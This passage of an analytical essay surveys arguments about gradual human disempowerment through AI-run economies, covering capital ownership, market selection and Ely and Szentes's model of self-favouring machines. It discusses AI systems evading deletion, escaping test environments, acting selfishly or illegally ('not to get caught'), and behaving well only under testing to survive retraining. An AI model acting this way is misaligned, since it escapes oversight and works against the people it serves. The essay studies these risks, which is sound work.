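Kulveit also doubted that formal power would keep giving people real power. He pointed to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, whose predecessors began collecting customs duties in about the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in these duties and could spend the money themselves. HMRC still collects in the king's name, but he has little say in how it does so or where the money goes. Kulveit thinks the owners of an AI-run economy could likewise receive an income on paper but have little control over how it was earned or used.

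A commenter objected that British monarchs did not lose their power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. James II lost his throne to a king who accepted tighter limits. Later, Britain lost its American colonies over unpopular taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. The commenter argued that British kings peacefully gave up their remaining power only after these defeats. On this view, the closest parallel would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is much more like an AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

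In 1760, George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed annual payment from Parliament. Nobody used violence to make him do so, but the violent struggles of the previous century had already settled that Parliament controlled taxation. A peaceful transfer may therefore depend on an earlier conflict that showed who would win.

Another commenter thought that the kings' usefulness also mattered. Medieval kings had great power in theory but depended on the nobles, who valued the crown as a way to settle disputes. Once kings gained the power they had long claimed, they lost this justification. Shareholders differ from kings because courts can enforce their ownership against a manager, while no higher court could enforce a king's claims against Parliament. The monarchy is therefore a better guide to what might happen to the leaders of states, or to owners whom the courts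 no longer protect.

More recently, in November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and five days later the company agreed to bring him back. The board had formal control but could not run the company without its staff. If AI had done their work and followed the board's instructions, their threat to leave would not have mattered. Automation could therefore give formal owners more power, as long as the AI obeys them.

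The exchange between Kulveit and Davidson is also largely about whom the AI would obey. Kulveit expects the AI systems in large institutions to serve the institution rather than any person. He thinks the people at the top of states and corporations are often more like servants of the organisation than its masters. Davidson asked why those people would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. Kulveit's original comment addresses this for governments. If the AI served the state in general, officials might merely approve its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist.

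The second option is less alarming for companies, since an owner who controls every decision is not a dictator in the same sense. Owners would still need to notice when the AI was growing the company at their expense. Suppose an owner wants to retire on the profits, but the AI keeps recommending that the company reinvest them. Even if that advice were sound every year, the owner could die without having spent the money.

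Krueger argued that people might also give up control knowingly. A leader might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI take over, and others might have to make similar deals to keep up. Davidson replied that people could instead hand control to AI that represented their interests. Krueger answered that such AI might perform much worse than less faithful systems, so competition would stop people from using it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much worse it performs. By the earlier reinvestment arithmetic, a cost of 1% of sales would slow an owner's growth by about one percentage point a year, which they could bear for decades. A cost of 20% would slow it by 20 points, and a rival without that cost would take about 12 years to overtake an owner who started with ten times as much capital.

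## Would people keep their share of capital?

If wages shrink to a small part of income, the human-demand objection will depend on people's income from capital. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would receive all income from capital, but this assumes that AI systems own nothing.

However, wealth is also subject to selection, because owners who save more or invest better than others gain a growing share of all capital. People would keep their share only if nobody else could own capital or if other owners had no lasting advantage over them.

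### An economy where all income comes from capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell asks what would happen if AI systems remained property. He starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks this claim was wrong about the past because machines needed workers. When the rich bought more machines, each extra machine earned less and wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

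If AI could do all the work, this limit would disappear. Capital's share of income would approach 100%, as it does in Restrepo's model, and Piketty's prediction would come true.

Incomes would depend on who owned the capital, and in the United States a small minority owns most of it. Trammell gives these figures for shares in listed companies that American households held in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks |
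|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The average household in the top 1% owns 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. Households in the bottom half hold about half of their wealth in property, and Trammell expects an ordinary house to gain little value from automation because it doesn't help to produce computers, robots or energy.

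Humanity could keep all of its capital while most people had hardly any. Trammell thinks that, without a steep worldwide tax on capital, a small group would eventually own almost everything. They would be the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or their heirs, who saved the most and invested for long-run growth.

### Selection among investors

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied which investors survive in the long run and which see their wealth dwindle to nothing. They began with complete markets, in which people can buy a claim on any possible event, such as a contract that pays out if a particular harvest fails in 2050. In such markets, survival depends only on an investor's patience and beliefs, not on their taste for risk.

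Other things being equal, these markets favour investors who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence), provided they did not rule out the truth at the start. Among these investors, markets favour those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate, because they learn faster.

Market selection can work slowly. Suppose each summer has a 50% chance of being dry. One investor knows this, but another thinks the chance is 60%. Each year, both split all their wealth between bets on "dry" and "wet" in proportion to the probabilities they believe. A dry summer raises the mistaken investor's wealth relative to the other's by a fifth (0.6 / 0.5), and a wet one lowers it by a fifth (0.4 / 0.5). After one summer of each kind, it is 4% lower, so the mistaken investor falls behind the other by about 2% a year on average.

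An investor who made this mistake but started with 99% of their combined wealth would typically stay ahead for about 225 years. If they had put the chance at 51%, they would stay ahead for about 23,000 years. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so a large mistake shrinks an investor's share of wealth much faster than a small one.

AI investors with better forecasts could slowly win people's wealth, but people could follow the same forecasts. Trammell expects that everyone with the same budget for advice will eventually get equally good advice. This protects people only if the adviser is aligned with its client, since the client would still lose wealth if the adviser favoured its own projects.

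Advice is less help with impatience, because someone who would rather spend their money now has made no mistake for an adviser to correct. Suppose two investors have the same beliefs, but one gives next year's consumption 2% less weight than the other. In a standard version of Blume and Easley's model, the impatient investor falls behind by about as much each year as the one who was wrong about the summers.

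In Blume and Easley's model, investors choose how much to save. Trammell adds that if everyone saves at the same rate instead, attitudes to risk matter. Almost all wealth then ends up with people who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40% each year. It gains 5% on average, but someone who puts in all their wealth is 10% poorer after one good year and one bad one (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). A Kelly investor puts in a quarter of their wealth and is 1.25% richer after the same two years (1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125). Their wealth outgrows that of both the person who invests everything and the person who avoids the risk.

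Real markets are incomplete, because investors cannot buy a claim on every event. Blume and Easley show that attitudes to risk can then affect who survives, and that markets may no longer select for accurate beliefs. They later found that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient. So the theory does not establish whether patient, well-advised people would keep their wealth or lose it to AI investors.

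### Investments that most people cannot buy

Real markets are incomplete partly because many firms do not sell shares to the public. Small new firms produce a lot of each year's economic growth, and while they are private, only their founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell reports that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

Researchers mainly attribute this rise to firms whose value lies in secret technology. Outsiders find it hard to judge what such a firm is worth, and publishing the details of its technology could make it worth less. Small savers will therefore pay less for a share than a large investor who can send experts to inspect the firm.

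If this closed 19% grew by 8% a year and the rest grew by 5%, the closed part would make up half of all corporate capital after 48 years. A saver who held a fund of listed companies would own a shrinking share of the total, even if she reinvested all her returns and her adviser made no mistakes.

Small savers have some indirect ways to invest in private firms. Listed companies can own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, and banks lend their customers' savings to private firms. AI might also make private firms easier to value, or make it cheaper to pool small savings. But Trammell thinks the rich will probably keep earning higher returns than the poor. He also points out that firms in a very unequal economy have less reason to go public, because hardly anyone outside the existing circle of investors would have money to invest.

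Closed markets only move wealth from some people to others as long as people own the private firms. Humanity's share of capital would be threatened if AI-run firms funded their own growth and people could not buy into them.

### What people consume and what they reinvest

Even if everyone can buy the same investments, people are at a disadvantage to any owner that does not consume. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and rivals own 1%. The rivals might be AI systems that hold property, or firms with no human owners. Both earn 5% a year on their capital, but people consume 30% of their return while the rivals reinvest all of theirs.

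People's capital then grows by 3.5% a year and the rivals' by 5%, which is a growth advantage of 1.5 percentage points. The rivals catch up after ln(99) / 0.015, or about 306 years. (If returns were higher and people still consumed 30% of them, it would happen proportionally sooner.)

If the rivals also invested better, earning 7% while people still earned 5%, they would catch up in only 131 years. People could not then keep their share by saving alone, because the rivals would catch up in 230 years even if people consumed nothing.

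With equal returns, however, the 306-year figure depends on people spending more as they get richer. They might not, since there is a limit to how much food they can eat or how many houses they can use. Suppose people own $99 and the rivals own $1, so that people consume $1.485 in the first year. If their consumption never grows, $29.70 invested at 5% interest will pay for it indefinitely. Their other $69.30 grows as fast as the rivals' dollar, so people's share of capital falls from 99% and settles at 98.6%.

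If consumption grows at a rate *h* below the return, people need to set aside $1.485 / (0.05 − *h*). The table shows how much they have left.

| Yearly growth in people's consumption | Wealth left after setting money aside | People's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $69.30 | 98.6% |
| 2% | $49.50 | 98.0% |
| 3% | $24.75 | 96.1% |
| 3.4% | $6.19 | 86.1% |
| 3.5% | $0 | 0% |

If consumption grows at 3.5%, it keeps pace with people's wealth, as it did in the original example. If it grows any more slowly, it eventually becomes a tiny fraction of wealth and the gap in growth closes. In that case, people would lose some of their share of capital, but the loss would eventually stop.

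But people might benefit little from keeping their share. If their consumption stayed at $1.485, they would still own over 98% of all capital after a century, but they would be consuming only 0.3% of their income from it. Almost all of the rest would go into machines that make more machines. People could change how they used this income at any time, so they would still have influence over the economy. But if they began to spend a constant fraction of their wealth, their share would start to fall again.

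### Can people copy their rivals?

The strategy-stealing assumption says that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy that a rival uses to gain resources, and so keep their share. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, borrowed the name from the mathematics of games, where some proofs show that a player does not lose because they could take over the opponent's strategy.

Suppose a rival wants money to cover the world in statues, while people want it for their children and holidays. Both first need factories and computing power. If people's AI can build whatever the rival's AI builds, the two sides differ only in how they eventually spend their money, and a rival that starts with 1% of the capital stays at about 1%.

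A rival that values growth for its own sake would never stop investing to spend its wealth, so people could keep their share of capital only by giving up everything they wanted wealth for. Such a rival might even destroy most of what it owned to expand slightly faster, and nobody with another use for those resources would want to do the same.

People may have other handicaps too. They have bodies to protect, and they need food and clean air, which a data centre does not. They may refuse to lie to customers or to use methods that cause suffering. They may also want to check that each new AI system shares their goals before trusting it with their money, while a less careful rival skips the checks.

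Whether these handicaps matter in the long run depends on how their cost changes as people get richer. Feeding and protecting eight billion people costs roughly the same however large the economy becomes, so it resembles the first row of the table. Refusing to cheat may cost a fixed percentage of every sale. That cost grows with the business, so a rival that cheats could eventually overtake people, although this might take centuries if the percentage were small.

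Agreements to limit growth would help with some rivals but not others. Two owners who want to enjoy their wealth might be wasting money on a race to expand, and both would gain by agreeing to slow down. But a rival that wants only growth would gain nothing from such an agreement, so people would have to prevent anyone from creating one or stop it from acquiring much capital. Whoever had the power to do that could also misuse it.

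This problem could arise even if nobody built an AI system with strange values. Rich people can already put money in a trust that supports their descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and Trammell expects more of them to do so. He also expects charitable foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. American foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets a year, but this would hardly restrain them if returns were much higher. A foundation that earned 50% and spent 5% would still reinvest nine tenths of its return.

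The arithmetic is the same when the rivals are human. If trusts that never spend owned 1% of capital and everyone else consumed 30% of a 5% return, the trusts would own half of all capital after 306 years. Humans would still own all of it on paper, but half of the economy would be run under instructions to keep growing, some of them written centuries earlier.

### Would firms that pay nobody grow faster?

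Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that competition between firms would itself produce rivals that do not consume. His argument is a thought experiment, which assumes extremely advanced AI and governments that exist mainly to serve markets. In simplified form, he writes the earnings that firms keep as

retained earnings = output − wages − (*i* + *δ*) × capital − taxes

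where *i* is the rate at which firms pay dividends and interest to households, and *δ* is the rate at which equipment loses value. Payments from one firm to another cancel out, because the equation covers all firms together.

Pueyo thinks that firms grow mainly by reinvesting their earnings, so selection favours whatever leaves them more to reinvest. Wages would fall to the minimum that workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines replaced them. Payments to households would fall to zero, because firms that made them "would probably be outcompeted by firms with no effective ownership" or by firms that belong to other firms. The remaining demand would come from firms buying equipment to grow. Pueyo compares people who live on the profits of such an economy to parasites, and does not expect the arrangement to last.

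Pueyo's argument treats every payment to a household as lost growth. But if a shareholder receives $100 in dividends and invests it in another firm, the money has only moved. Human-owned firms as a group lose growth only when shareholders spend the dividends on themselves. Like the reinvestment example, the argument therefore has little force if consumption becomes a tiny fraction of wealth.

Payouts to investors can also help a firm grow. Suppose two firms each earn 10% on their capital. One has no owners and reinvests everything, so it grows by 10% a year. The other pays out 3%, but because it has a record of paying, investors buy new shares worth 5% of its capital each year, so it grows by 12%. The firm without owners can borrow but has no shares to sell. Selling shares matters most for young firms, which often have more opportunities than their own earnings can fund.

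It is also unclear who would own the firms that Pueyo has in mind. A firm can belong to another firm, but the chain of ownership usually ends with people or a government. It can also end with a foundation, which has no owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. But people run that foundation, and it gives away a lot of money.

In principle, two firms could own each other and have no other owners, but the law makes this hard to exploit. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, a subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent, so any outside shareholder would have a say in the parent that the subsidiary lacked.

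Someone would also have to create the first firms without owners, and would give up the chance to sell them by doing so. A few founders might do this for a cause, but their firms would start with a small share of capital and could take centuries to gain a large one.

Payments to households could shrink even if people kept their shares. Pueyo suggests that firms could encourage investors to identify with them, as some firms do with employees, so that investors ask for less money. An owner who is proud of a company's growth may never want to take money out of it. People would then lose capital more slowly because they would consume less, but they would also benefit less from it.

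### The example of the landed aristocracy

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks people would lose most of their share of capital even if they owned everything at the start and nobody used force. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats could have bought the new factories and railways, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor or irrelevant force.

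Millidge gives several reasons. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital that offered much higher returns than farmland. Most of the growth went to new firms, and nobody could buy a stake in all of them. Some firms also needed little outside money, because an industrialist could start with one small factory and use its profits to build the next. Finally, investors understood the new businesses less well than the managers did, so they had limited control even over the firms they owned.

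Landowners also struggled to charge industrialists what the land was worth to them. Suppose a farmer could earn £10 a year from a plot and a mill owner could earn £100. Landlords who compete for tenants will charge the mill owner little more than £10, so the mill owner keeps nearly £90. Even a landlord without competitors might not realize that the mill owner could earn £100 from the plot. Millidge expects AI systems to profit from human investors' ignorance in the same way and reinvest the gains.

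Millidge argues that even if only 1% of the value leaked to AI systems in each round of growth, the losses would compound until people had almost nothing. This is true in the very long run, but the speed depends on the size of the leak. Suppose all capital earns 5% a year and everyone reinvests everything. People's share of capital then halves after about 1,400 years if 1% of their return leaks to AI systems, and after 28 years if half of it does. Millidge believes that existing owners probably captured less than half of the value in the Industrial Revolution and still do today, but he gives no data for this.

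Some of Trammell's figures support the comparison. Natural resources now earn only about 5% of the world's income, far less than in the distant past, so aristocrats who had kept all their farmland would still have lost most of their share of income. Urban land, which the 5% leaves out, has done much better. The Grosvenor family gained the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia through a marriage in 1677, and it is still one of the richest families in Britain. This is only one family, but its success suggests that an aristocratic family's fortune depended heavily on which land it happened to own.

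Homeowners with no other wealth may be the people today most like the aristocrats, because they own a kind of capital that an automated economy hardly needs. Shareholders are better placed because the firms they own can buy the new machines, but they would have to keep making good choices. Farmland lasts for centuries, but AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, according to an estimate Trammell cites, which leaves about 3% after ten years. Owners therefore couldn't keep their share of the world's computing power just by refusing to sell, as a family could with an estate.

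Millidge's comparison is limited in the same way as Barnett's, because the aristocrats lost out to other people, who could own what they built. If AI systems are property, the mill owner's £90 goes to whoever owns the AI. Trammell therefore expects old fortunes to last longer, the opposite of what Millidge expects. Some new fortunes now go to founders who started with little, but this source of turnover disappears once AI systems do the founders' work. One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment on Trammell's essay that AI systems would end up owning the capital and humanity's share would fall to roughly zero.

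Millidge sees little economic reason to build AI systems that act independently instead of working for an owner. He thinks they are more likely to come about through mistakes or malice, or because firms gradually give their AI more autonomy. His forecast therefore depends on systems that he does not expect markets to demand directly.

A commenter on Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued that aristocrats acted as individuals, not as a class with a common interest in keeping power, and that many had no reason to keep others down. A landowner who sold a field to a railway company made money, even if railways weakened landowners in general. AI systems could come to own capital in a similar way. A person might gain by letting an AI system own some property, and each such decision would slightly reduce humanity's share.

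### AI-run corporations with human owners

An AI system cannot open a bank account or buy shares in its own name, but the law already leaves some room for software to run organisations. Delaware requires corporate directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations whose members govern them through computer code. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe these laws in *How to Count AIs* and propose going further with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp.

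The main aim of A-corps is to help identify which AI system caused a harm, which is difficult when systems copy themselves and vanish within minutes. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems would run it, and each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate. The AI manager could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. A public register would record the A-corp's human owners.

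The proposal would rule out AI-run firms without owners, because every A-corp would have to belong to identifiable people. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI systems to use A-corps when they act in public. A system outside the scheme would then struggle to buy computing power, since sellers would prefer customers they could sue.

But a person could own an A-corp without deciding what it did. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its most senior AI managers. They argue that selection would encourage this, because A-corps that handed power to AI systems with conflicting goals would waste their resources and go out of business. This selection makes a firm pursue its goals consistently, whether or not its owner shares them.

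An owner who disliked those goals could take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. But Arbel and colleagues note that if the A-corp were doing well, the owner might prefer to pay its AI managers a salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own purposes. The AI systems would then in effect earn wages, and people would no longer receive all income.

Suppose an AI manager earns 5% a year on an owner's capital without a salary and 6% with one, and the salary is a tenth of the return. An owner who pays the salary keeps 5.4%, so it is worth paying. If every owner paid it, and both people and AI systems reinvested everything, people would be about 50% richer after a century than if they had refused. But they would direct only 55% of all capital, even though they would still be registered as the owners of all of it.

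Arbel and colleagues accept that AI systems might come to control much of the economy through A-corps. They reply that the gains from automation have to go somewhere, and that without A-corps they might go to the few companies that develop AI. They add that people could still vote for taxes and limits on A-corps. On this view, political power keeps the economy in human hands, and owning capital is not enough by itself.

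## Can markets weed out AI systems that favour their own spread?

Selection can act on AI systems as well as on the firms and investors that use them. Some systems gain users and copies, while developers withdraw others. Even if people hold all the money, a system that is slightly better at getting itself copied could spread while serving them slightly worse. Buyers can stop it only if they can tell it apart from the rest.

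### Does competition favour selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning they will pursue their own interests with little regard for people. His premises are that competition between companies and between countries may shape AI more than its developers' intentions do, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Even if some developers build altruistic AI, he expects others to build less altruistic systems that outcompete it.

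In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the options of the first and a few more, so he expects it to do better in general, even if it rarely breaks the law.

Suppose both AIs handle a firm's taxes, and an illegal scheme would save $10,000 but carry a 5% risk of a $100,000 fine. The second AI uses the scheme and gains $5,000 on average. If the fine were $300,000, it would not use the scheme and would do as well as the first AI. So, leaving aside buyers' preferences, the second AI never does worse on average if it judges the risks correctly. But an AI that would cheat the tax authority might also cheat its user, and buyers who know this may prefer the first AI.

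Hendrycks also expects human oversight to fade gradually. A company might check its AI's advertisements carefully at first and stop after a year without mistakes. Later, it might give the AI a bank account and the power to hire staff. He thinks selection could then work quickly, because its effect depends on the number of generations, and AI systems could go through millions or billions of them in a human lifetime.

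### Buyers as breeders

AI systems become selfish over many generations only if selfish systems leave more copies than others. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that whether this happens depends on who does the selecting. Many dog breeds, for example, are obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing.

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By that standard, AI is domesticated today, because people decide which systems to train, release and withdraw.

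Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select the most lethal AI it could find. Selection by buyers protects people only from traits that the buyers dislike.

Competition can make a technology safer when customers care about safety. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where airlines compete on their safety records and regulators set standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. But while passengers notice a crash, they might never notice an AI travel agent slightly favouring one airline.

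Boudry and Friederich accept that engineers understand AI systems much less well than aircraft, but reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but breeders were still choosing the traits they wanted.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less reassured. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that people can test only how a complex AI system behaves, and that tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They had also objected that breeders selected animals for traits such as fur and milk, which did not make them harder to control, while developers select AI for greater cognitive ability. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. However,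 a chess program only chooses moves on a board, so it has few ways to escape control.

Both sides agree that AI would be dangerous if it went feral, as domesticated animals do when they escape and breed by themselves. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for feral AI systems that compete for survival over many generations. Attempts to delete such systems would favour those best at evading deletion, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, but not a permanent victory for feral AI. In *What Does AI Want?*, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

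Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They add that this ability did not evolve, but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. A reader of Boudry's essay cited OpenAI agents that broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This shows that AI can escape human control, but not that the agents passed on a tendency to escape.

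The debate about domestication leaves out the possibility that buyers could control which AI systems spread and want only useful ones, but still choose badly because they cannot see small differences between the systems.

### An economy in which machines build machines

The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes study this possibility in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In their model, each machine consists of hardware and the AI software that runs it. Machines use electricity to make new machines and consumption goods, such as food. They last for one round of production, so the economy must keep replacing them.

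In the model, people own all the firms and the entire fixed supply of electricity, and they can unplug any machine. AI systems own nothing. People therefore have everything that the human-demand objection requires except full knowledge of what they are buying.

To see how many machines people would want, suppose *H* million machines share the electricity and produce 4*H* / (*H* + 1) million units of output. Each unit is either a new machine or a unit of goods.

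| Machines (millions) | Output (millions) | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

People do best with one million machines, each of which makes one replacement and one unit of goods. With three million machines, output is higher, but all of it goes into replacing them.

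In the model, a single number, *h*, describes each AI. The first *h* units of output from the machine running it are new machines with the same software, and the rest is goods. An AI with *h* = 1 replaces itself exactly. If a copying error raises *h* to 1.05, a hundred machines make 105 new ones instead of 100, and five fewer units of goods. The firm decides how much electricity to give each machine, but the AI controls how the output is divided.

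Boudry argues that AI systems have no drives except those people program into them. Even if he is right, a machine with a high *h* could spread, because it only has to make more copies than other machines do.

### When buyers can read the software

Suppose a machine, a unit of goods and the electricity for one machine each cost $1. A firm that buys and runs a normal machine spends $2 and makes $2 worth of output. With a self-favouring machine of *h* = 1.05, the firm makes 1.05 machines and 0.95 units of goods. If the new machines sell at the normal price, this output is also worth $2, so the firm has no reason to avoid self-favouring machines.

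If buyers can see *h*, however, they may worry about the resale price. Suppose the price of a self-favouring machine falls to 90 cents. A firm that buys and runs one spends $1.90 and takes in $1.895 (0.95 + 1.05 × 0.90). Fewer firms want one, so the price falls further. At a price of zero, the machine turns $1 of electricity into 95 cents' worth of goods and some machines that nobody will buy, so its owner switches it off.

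Ely and Szentes use this kind of price difference to show that full transparency can make the efficient outcome stable, meaning that a few machines with different software cannot outgrow the rest. Transparency lets buyers pay less for exactly the machines that serve people less well. It does not guarantee stability, because self-favouring machines would still spread if they kept their normal price.

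If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at the same price and receive the same electricity. The number of machines with *h* = 1.05 then grows by 5% in each generation. An AI that made only machines would double its numbers.

As self-favouring machines take over, more machines share the same electricity, so each produces less. Because each one makes new machines first, the supply of goods shrinks. In the example, the number of machines grows from one million to three million. Each machine can then make only one replacement, so there are no goods left for people.

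People still own every firm and all the electricity, but the electricity is worthless because no machine turns it into anything they want. Introducing a machine that makes fewer copies of itself and more goods would not help. With *h* = 0.9, it would make some goods but only 0.9 replacements, so its line would die out. Even a machine with *h* = 1 would make no goods, because its small share of the electricity would run out once it had replaced itself.

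This outcome challenges Davidson's argument that every chain of sales ends with a person who wants the product. Here, firms use machines to make machines for other firms, and the chain need not reach a person.

### When buyers see a noisy signal

Buyers usually know something about a machine, even if they cannot read its software. Ely and Szentes therefore let buyers see a signal equal to the number of new machines the machine's maker produced, plus a random error between −*a* and +*a*.

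If *a* is 0.1, a normal machine gives a reading between 0.9 and 1.1. A machine with a reading of 1.12 must therefore be self-favouring, but one with a reading of 1.08 could be normal. When almost all machines are normal, buyers attribute a reading of 1.08 to chance and pay the usual price.

Suppose buyers respond as harshly as possible to readings above 1 + *a* and destroy all the new machines. The number of self-favouring machines then changes in each generation by a factor of

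*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. The first term is the reproductive advantage, and the second is the chance of escaping punishment.

The table shows the result when *a* is 0.1, assuming that errors become steadily rarer as they get larger, with none beyond 0.1.

| Extra machines made | Chance of a reading above 1.1 | Growth per generation |
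|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.03% | +0.22% |
| 0.5% | 0.13% | +0.37% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |

The market eliminates machines that make 5% too many copies, as the human-demand objection predicts, but machines that make 1% too many still spread. Halving the deviation from 1% to 0.5% halves the reproductive advantage but cuts the chance of punishment to a quarter. The chance falls so fast because only errors close to the maximum, which are very rare, can reveal a small deviation.

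In general, the growth factor changes with *h* at a rate of

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *g* is the probability density of the error. At *h* = 1, *G* is 1 and *g* is 0, so the rate is 1. A small enough deviation therefore always gains more from extra copies than it loses through punishment. Better measurement makes the successful deviations smaller but never eliminates them. Ely and Szentes conclude that with any imperfection in the signal, the only stable outcome is the one in which people consume nothing.

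This conclusion depends on large errors being rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1% too many copies would have a 5% chance of punishment, so its line would shrink. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the probability density of errors is continuous. The assumption is reasonable, since measurement errors often become rarer as they get larger, but it means their result does not cover every imperfection.

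The result also depends on buyers punishing only readings that a good machine could never give. If errors followed a normal distribution, any reading would be possible, so buyers would punish nobody. A stricter buyer would mostly throw away good machines, so firms have little incentive to be strict.

But a rule that applied to every firm could prevent the disaster, even though buyers in the model have no individual reason to prevent it. Suppose firms had to scrap every machine with a reading above 1.08. They would scrap 2% of normal machines and 4.5% of machines that made 1% too many copies. The number of machines that made too many copies would then shrink by about 1.6% per generation relative to normal machines, instead of growing by 0.5%. People would give up about 2% of their goods to replace the scrapped machines.

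### How long would it take?

Ely and Szentes show which outcomes are stable but not how soon the economy would reach them, though their growth factor allows a rough estimate. With the errors described above, the deviation that spreads fastest when *a* is small makes about *a*² extra copies and has a growth advantage of about *a*²/2 per generation. When *a* is 0.1, the advantage is 0.5%, and self-favouring machines need about 930 generations to go from 1% of all machines to half.

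| Largest error | Generations from 1% to half | If a generation lasts five years | One month | One day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 46 | 230 years | 4 years | 7 weeks |
| ±10% | 930 | 4,700 years | 78 years | 2.5 years |
| ±1% | 92,000 | 460,000 years | 7,700 years | 250 years |

The spread could be faster if buyers were less harsh than this calculation assumes. People would still have some goods when self-favouring machines made up half of all machines. If all machines made 1% too many copies, it would take about another 110 generations for their number to triple and leave no goods for people.

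Making measurements ten times as accurate slows the spread about a hundredfold. This supports the slow-selection objection if each generation lasts as long as a computer. Hendrycks's point about generations matters most for software that can spread across existing computers without waiting for new hardware. Even then, a one-day generation is realistic only if new copies find users or owners within a day.

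### What the model leaves out

The least realistic assumption today is that machines copy their own software onto the machines they build. A chip factory does not determine what software its chips will run. An owner could keep a clean copy of the original software and install it on each new machine, so copying errors would never build up.

Ely and Szentes also consider a less literal kind of reproduction, in which AI helps to train other AI. Keeping a clean copy is then less useful, because developers want the new system to differ from the old one. If an AI slightly favoured successors with its own habits, its developers might mistake the bias for part of the improvement. But they could also remove the bias in the next round of training, which nobody can do in Ely and Szentes's model.

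Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. Real buyers could combine readings from many copies of the same software. With the errors in the example, a single reading is typically off by about four percentage points, but the average of 270 readings is typically off by only a quarter of a point, so a 1% deviation would stand out. However, buyers would have to know which machines shared the same software and reject machines on strong evidence, without proof.

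The model also assumes that the errors never change. Better inspection tools could reduce them, but selection might also favour software that wrongly appears normal when inspected. For example, an AI might behave well only in situations that resemble a test. Boudry thinks developers would retrain such a system, as they do now when they find bad behaviour. Retraining works for the deception they find, but the deception that survives may be the kind they are worst at finding.

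Nobody in the model is liable for what a machine's copies do. In the earlier example, a firm breaks even by running a self-favouring machine, so even a small expected fine would give it a reason to avoid one. But a fine would not help the firm recognise such a machine, so liability may work better alongside audits.

Finally, firms in the model must use every machine they have. If they could scrap surplus machines for free, a takeover by machines that made 1% too many copies would reduce people's goods by only 1%. Ely and Szentes say free disposal would complicate the analysis without changing it qualitatively. Presumably, machines that made 2% too many copies could spread next, then machines that made even more. People would then have many more generations to notice what was happening.

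### Could competition make AI systems cooperate?

In Ely and Szentes's model, the machines all end up doing the same thing. Millidge argued in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025 that competition often has a different result. He was responding to the fear that if AI systems can copy themselves quickly, they might compete so fiercely that they lose whatever values people gave them and care only about reproducing. He associates this fear with Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*.

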